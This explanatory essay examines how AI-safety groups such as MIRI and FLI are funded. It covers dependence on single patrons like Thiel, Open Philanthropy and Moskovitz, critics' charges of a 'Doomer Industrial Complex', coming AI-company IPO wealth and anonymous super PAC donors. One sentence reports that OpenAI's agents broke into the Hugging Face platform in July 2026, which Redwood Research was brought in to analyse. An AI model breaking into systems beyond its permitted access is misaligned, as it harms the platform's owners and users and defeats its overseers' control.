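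Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025) also credits the letter with contributing to hearings, new EU rules and Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments had other reasons to act that year, above all the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate. The laboratories didn't agree to the pause the letter called for.

The best evidence about access comes from Brussels. Politico, as relayed by NEWS.am, described FLI as a Musk-backed lobbying group and mentioned worries that it distracted people from more pressing problems. It also found that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the EU's AI Act, against the wishes of Google and Microsoft. Most people agreed FLI had been effective, and one called its staff pragmatic. Evidently, European officials could dislike Musk and still find FLI useful.

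Officials were still willing to work with FLI in 2026. In March, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps. In September, FLI joined six governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross in sponsoring a forum in New York, where ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty.

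## Did the organizations escape dependence on one patron?

MIRI and FLI no longer depend on their first large donors. MIRI replaced Thiel with richer patrons, and in 2021 one man gave FLI so much cryptocurrency that it hardly needs donors now. Many newer groups get most of their money from a funder that hadn't yet made AI a priority when Thiel was giving.

### MIRI's new patrons

In the summer of 2015, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. MIRI's executive director, Soares (2015), called it the organization's biggest fundraiser ever. Some gave far more than others because large donors who would normally have offered matching funds contributed directly that year. The fundraiser brought in about 40 percent of MIRI's 2015 income.

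Soares had said that MIRI could expand to ten core researchers with $500,000, recruit top mathematicians from around the world with $1.5 million, and start a second research team with $6 million. The drive passed $500,000 but fell far short of $1.5 million. MIRI's usual supporters could pay for modest growth, but MIRI needed larger donors to carry out its more ambitious plans.

| Year | Donor | Amount | Form |
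|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Over two years |
| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 | Yearly spending limit until 2025 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | Surprise gift |
| 2026 | Anonymous | $2.9 million | To complete a fundraiser |
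| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Personal gift |

MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143 in all, nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's total. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, together with money still due from the previous one, provided $4.38 million a year. That was roughly 60 percent of the budget MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years, which implies yearly spending of about $7.3 million. The 2015 fundraising drive would have covered 9 percent of a year's spending at that level. MIRI still had small donors, but its budget had grown too large for them to cover alone.

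Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to provide $1.46 million of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with him, but other funders covered his share and MIRI received the full amount. A large intermediary can thus protect its grantees from the loss of one donor, although they then depend more on the intermediary. But a smaller funder gave MIRI $300,000 that year, half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected.

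MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the anonymous 2021 gift in each of the next four years, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The limit made it harder for MIRI to expand quickly and then run out of money. It also meant the gift could pay for between a third and a half of MIRI's work in those years without further action from the donor.

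This investor ranks first on MIRI's list of its largest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy, so outsiders can't check the politics or business interests of MIRI's top listed donor. Five of the twelve donors on the list made their money in cryptocurrency, so a fall in cryptocurrency prices could reduce what all five can give. MIRI suspected that such a fall had reduced its donations at the end of 2025.

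### The 2025 fundraiser

By then Open Philanthropy's grants had ended. Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* in December 2024 that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, among them the rationality community, which he said included MIRI.

In December 2025 MIRI launched its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million (MIRI, 2025). Until about 2022 it had mainly done technical research, but now it mainly warned the public and politicians about superintelligence. It didn't know how many of its old supporters would pay for that.

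MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from about 350 people and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of the donors were new, and they gave 38 percent of the $1.8 million. More than two thirds of the $1.8 million arrived on or after Christmas Day. The fundraiser was the most successful in MIRI's history but reached only 57 percent of its target.

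In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the shortfall in MIRI's fundraiser. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and one of the two people behind Good Ventures, gave $10 million. His fortune, which had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was again MIRI's main source of new money.

### Did dependence fall or move?

MIRI got a larger share of its funding from its top donor of the year in 2026 than in 2010. The last column gives an estimate of the effective number of donors, which is the number of donors giving equal amounts that would make funding just as concentrated.

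| Period | Largest donor | Top-donor share | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Peter Thiel | About 33% of donations | 3 to 9 |
| 2020–21 | Open Philanthropy | About 60% of the predicted budget | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| December 2025 to early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | About 61% of the fundraiser and the two gifts after it | 2.3 to 2.4 |

The shares aren't perfectly comparable. Moskovitz's gift will probably last several years. If it is spread over three, each year's portion would cover about 42 percent of the $8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2026. The figure for 2020–21 assumes that other donors, rather than savings, would cover the rest of the budget. With either adjustment, the largest donor's share is still larger than Thiel's was in 2010.

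MIRI's savings have changed much more than its dependence on a single donor. If every donor had stopped giving at the end of 2010, the Singularity Institute could have kept going for about eight months. MIRI expected to end 2025 with about $10 million before counting the fundraiser, and it said the new money roughly tripled its reserves. With spending of $8 million a year, those reserves would last about three years. Moskovitz provides a larger share of the funding than Thiel did, but he would find it harder to force a quick change by threatening to stop giving. MIRI depended first on Thiel, then on Open Philanthropy, and then on Moskovitz himself, but its savings made that dependence less dangerous.

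### Did Open Philanthropy steer MIRI?

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI alongside its grants, so outsiders can compare what the funder wanted with what MIRI did. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead because it doubted that MIRI's research on agent foundations would do much to reduce the risks from AI. It still had these doubts after one of its officers had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Its advisers thought the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning.

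Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It wanted MIRI to have closer contact with universities and more practical experience with machine learning.

MIRI had a financial reason to listen to Open Philanthropy, which wrote that to keep funding MIRI after two years, it would probably need either a stronger case for the research or impressive results from MIRI's newer agenda based on machine learning. MIRI had announced that agenda in May 2016, before the grant, but the two organizations had been talking for years, so MIRI may have guessed what Open Philanthropy would like.

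MIRI won more money with logical induction, a result from its older agenda. Logical induction is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. For example, before anyone calculates the millionth digit of pi, a reasoner might give each possible digit a 10 percent chance, then revise those chances as it finds patterns or completes more of the calculation. A leading machine learning researcher reviewed this work very favourably, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $1.25 million a year. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought there was now a better case that the research might prove extremely valuable.

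Open Philanthropy changed its position more than MIRI did in this disagreement. Its grants were for general support, so MIRI could choose its own projects. In 2018 MIRI began keeping much of its new research private because it feared the work would help people build dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy still made its largest grant to MIRI two years later, and a funder trying to control the research would presumably have wanted to see more of it.

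MIRI didn't become much more diplomatic either. Yudkowsky wrote his post about dying with dignity in 2022, and in 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both came after the two years covered by the last large grant, so they are weaker evidence that MIRI resisted pressure while it needed the money.

Open Philanthropy affected how much research MIRI could do. Its refusal in 2016 probably kept the agent foundations team smaller for a year, and its later grants helped MIRI grow. Open Philanthropy also seems to have worried about its own dominance. In 2017 it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, and it relied on a committee for the 2019 and 2020 grants. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that the committee's combined judgments determined the size of the 2020 grant, which still pushed Open Philanthropy's share of the budget above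 half.

### FLI's half a billion dollars

FLI's money came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. In 2021 Buterin divided a large holding of it between FLI and a pandemic charity called CryptoRelief. FLI's half was worth about $650 million to $665 million on paper. Buterin assumed the charities would cash out $10 million to $25 million at most, according to remarks quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. He later said FLI had cashed out about $500 million.

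The paper value was too high because it assumed every token could be sold at the latest market price, but selling many tokens lowers the price. Suppose a charity owns 100 tokens priced at $10 each, and the price falls by 50 cents after every ten it sells. The first ten bring in $100, the next ten $95, and the last ten $55. The charity receives $775 for tokens worth $1,000 on paper. By selling gradually, FLI apparently received about the same proportion of its tokens' paper value.

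The money works like an endowment. If $500 million earned 4 percent a year after inflation, FLI could spend $20 million a year, more than Musk has given it in total, without using up the original sum. FLI can therefore refuse donations from AI companies, as it now does, without laying off staff. Buterin can criticize FLI but has little power over it, because he has already made the payment.

An endowment also removes the check that donors provide. MIRI had to answer Open Philanthropy's questions in 2016 and persuade 350 people in 2025 that its new strategy was worth supporting. Donors can be wrong, but having to convince them gives an organization a reason to explain itself and some warning when people lose confidence in it. If every donor had abandoned FLI after the Swedish grant scandal in 2023, it could still have paid its staff. The people who run FLI now have much of the freedom that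 a rich patron usually has, though its board, charity law and the press can still restrain it, and it needs allies for its campaigns.

### One donor for most of a field

Few groups are as lucky as FLI. Todd estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often 80 percent of the income of the groups it funded. The second figure can be higher because it leaves out the groups Good Ventures doesn't fund. For example, if Good Ventures provided 60 percent of the field's money and the groups it didn't fund received a quarter of the total, it would provide 80 percent of the money for the rest. A group that gets 80 percent of its income from one donor has the equivalent of at most about 1.6 equal donors.

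Todd wrote in a personal capacity and based his estimates partly on his experience as an SFF recommender. He listed the work that Good Ventures had stopped supporting:

- many think tanks that lean Republican, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and on controlling explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality as well as MIRI
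- outreach to high school students

It also gave little or nothing to most agent foundations research, political campaigns (which foundations can't legally fund), and many think tanks outside the United States, some of which didn't want to appear influenced by an American organization. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could seek only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant in SFF's 2024 round.

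By choosing which groups to fund, Good Ventures can reshape the field without asking any group to change, with much the same result as if it had told them what to work on. The groups it funds can hire, while the others have to compete for the remaining money. A young researcher choosing between two subjects may then pick the one with jobs.

### What the remedies cost

SFF is one alternative, since its recommenders can support work that Good Ventures won't. Todd said that its 2024 round gave more than $19 million, above the planned $5 million to $15 million, but still didn't fill all the gaps. Many people help decide where SFF's money goes, but most of it comes from Tallinn, so an applicant who turns from Good Ventures to SFF still relies mainly on one rich donor. The process also takes a lot of the recommenders' time.

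Other pooled funds combine gifts from several donors and let a small team choose the grants. Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund has given MIRI a total of $788,994, only about 5 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave. Donors to a pooled fund also give up most of their say over where the money goes, and the fund's managers become another gatekeeper.

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets and lets each make grants. Todd recommended Manifund, which runs a regranting programme, for small grants, often to individuals. Regrantors can act quickly and find new groups that need less than $250,000, which a large funder may overlook. But one person deciding quickly is more likely to back friends or miss a problem. Todd also hoped that small donors would find promising groups and pass them on to Open Philanthropy, which could fund their expansion. A group that succeeds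 this way may therefore end up with the same main funder as everyone else.

Several large funders can also support the same group. FAR.AI, a technical safety organization, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. Having several large funders is probably the best protection against losing one patron, but the group must satisfy them all at once, which is easier for conventional technical research than for a project only one enthusiastic donor understands.

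Open Philanthropy has itself tried to attract more donors. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly to show that it no longer worked mainly for one couple. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion altogether, so outside donors provided about a fifth. Little of that may have gone to AI safety. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors gave over $300 million on its advice in the two years before the name change, mostly for global health.

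Even if outsiders eventually supply most of the money, Coefficient's staff will still advise on where it goes. SFF, by contrast, has one main donor and many advisers. Coefficient's model is therefore safer for a group worried that its donor might go bankrupt, while SFF's is safer for a group worried that one set of experts dislikes its ideas.

### The attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Concentrated funding has made the organizations easy to criticize. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that one billionaire's money was leading lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes instead of the harm AI was already doing.

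In 2025 the attack came from the political right instead. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and a former PayPal colleague of Thiel's, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex" and implies that these groups keep warning of disaster because the warnings bring in grants.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of AI risk groups, argues that Open Philanthropy's money dominates the field. Percentages can exaggerate this dominance if they mix past grants with projected ones. If a donor has given $50 million of a field's $100 million, its share is 50 percent. Counting another $50 million that it is expected to give raises this to 67 percent. But the funding is concentrated, whatever the exact percentage. Todd, who is sympathetic to these groups, thought that more than half of the money came from one source.

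Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the funding as something that neither government nor business would provide. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government wouldn't move as fast as AI and that people shouldn't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. Government safety institutes have also had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument even if most voters wouldn't choose them.

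Berger's answer explains why somebody should pay for this work, but not why one funder should pay for most of it. MIRI's experience is a better reply to Sacks. A funder that rewarded predictions of doom would have favoured MIRI above all. Open Philanthropy did think MIRI's unusual pessimism added useful variety to the field, but it doubted the research, so in 2016 it gave much less than it had considered giving. Good Ventures later stopped supporting MIRI. Moskovitz's $10 million weakens this reply somewhat, since MIRI had become more alarming by the time he gave it.

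Good Ventures probably made the political problem worse by being reluctant to fund Republican-leaning think tanks. A grant to a conservative group would have been an obvious reply to critics who called the field partisan. Avoiding such groups left AI safety with fewer allies in the party that won the 2024 election.

### Waiting for Anthropic and OpenAI to list

A new source of money may soon be much larger than any of these funders. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares in their companies, and some plan to give away much of their wealth. Smith reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two AI companies' stock market listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $300 billion.

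Berger calculated that donors spending a tenth of Ransohoff's figure each year would give around $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That would be only 6 or 7 percent of American charitable giving, which reached $617 billion in 2025. In *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), Semafor expected tens of billions of dollars to go to causes linked to effective altruism.

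These estimates appeared before the listings. In early September 2026 both companies still planned to list later in the year, and Berger said Coefficient had basically no idea how much it would receive. OpenAI has periodically let staff sell shares privately, so employees don't always have to wait for a listing. But most of the expected money still depends on a stock price untested on the open market, much like the money from Buterin's tokens before FLI sold them.

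Not all of the money will go to AI safety. Supporters of farm animal welfare have held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to interest employees in their cause. Fortune described a matching campaign by the charity FarmKind that was connected with this effort. The campaign's first $250,000 ran out in less than two days, and it went on to raise $2.3 million.

If a lot of money does arrive, safety groups could become more independent. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes Ransohoff's view that there will soon be more money than anyone can absorb. Donors would then have to compete for good projects, and a group that disliked one donor's demands could go to another. But this works only if donors decide separately. Smith expects Coefficient and the new OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money, and even many donors would give a group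 little more choice than Moskovitz did if they all followed Coefficient's advice.

### Paid by the people they examine

The new donors' wealth depends on the companies that safety groups are supposed to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyze the attack. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

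Donations could fall along with the companies' value. If investors lost confidence in AI after a serious accident, safety groups could lose funding just when people most needed them to investigate.

The other danger is a conflict of interest. Suppose an Anthropic employee has promised a safety group $8 million in shares that she hasn't yet sold. If the group publishes a report that makes Anthropic's share price fall by 5 percent, the gift shrinks by $400,000, so the group has a reason to soften the report even if nobody asks it to. It could avoid that loss by accepting only cash, but the donor might still own other shares and dislike the report.

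A group might also find it easier to criticize a rival of its donors' company. Coefficient is popular with Anthropic's executives, and Redwood was investigating OpenAI. Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation" and said it didn't have the same personal stake in the companies' rivalry. Coefficient also shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues. There is no sign that Coefficient influenced Redwood's findings, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood. A better test will be whether groups that Anthropic employees support are equally willing to publish damaging findings about Anthropic.

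### Who paid for the safety campaign's election ads?

Some money from AI company staff has already gone into politics. Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates stricter rules for AI, gives money to three super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to, so voters see only the nonprofit's name when it gives to a super PAC.

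In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs through Public First Action. The group's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it went toward influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other, anonymous donors. Anthropic's condition may matter less than it seems, because its gift could pay for other activities and leave more of the anonymous money for elections.

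Six people had given to the super PACs openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave the most of the six, $500,000. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he had donated to counter the AI industry's political spending. Public First Action said its policy was not to comment on its donors.

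Cohen is right that other political groups do this. But Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, and its main opponent disclosed more about its donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, names all its donors, including the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though it also supports a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.

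Anonymity can protect donors from harassment, and OpenAI's subpoenas gave them reason to want it. It is easier to defend for a gift to MIRI's research, which other people can judge on its merits, than for an election advertisement, where voters may reasonably want to know who is trying to persuade them. Secrecy also makes it harder for safety groups to answer Sacks, because a campaign has to be able to say who is paying if it wants to show that it isn't a front for one billionaire or one AI company.
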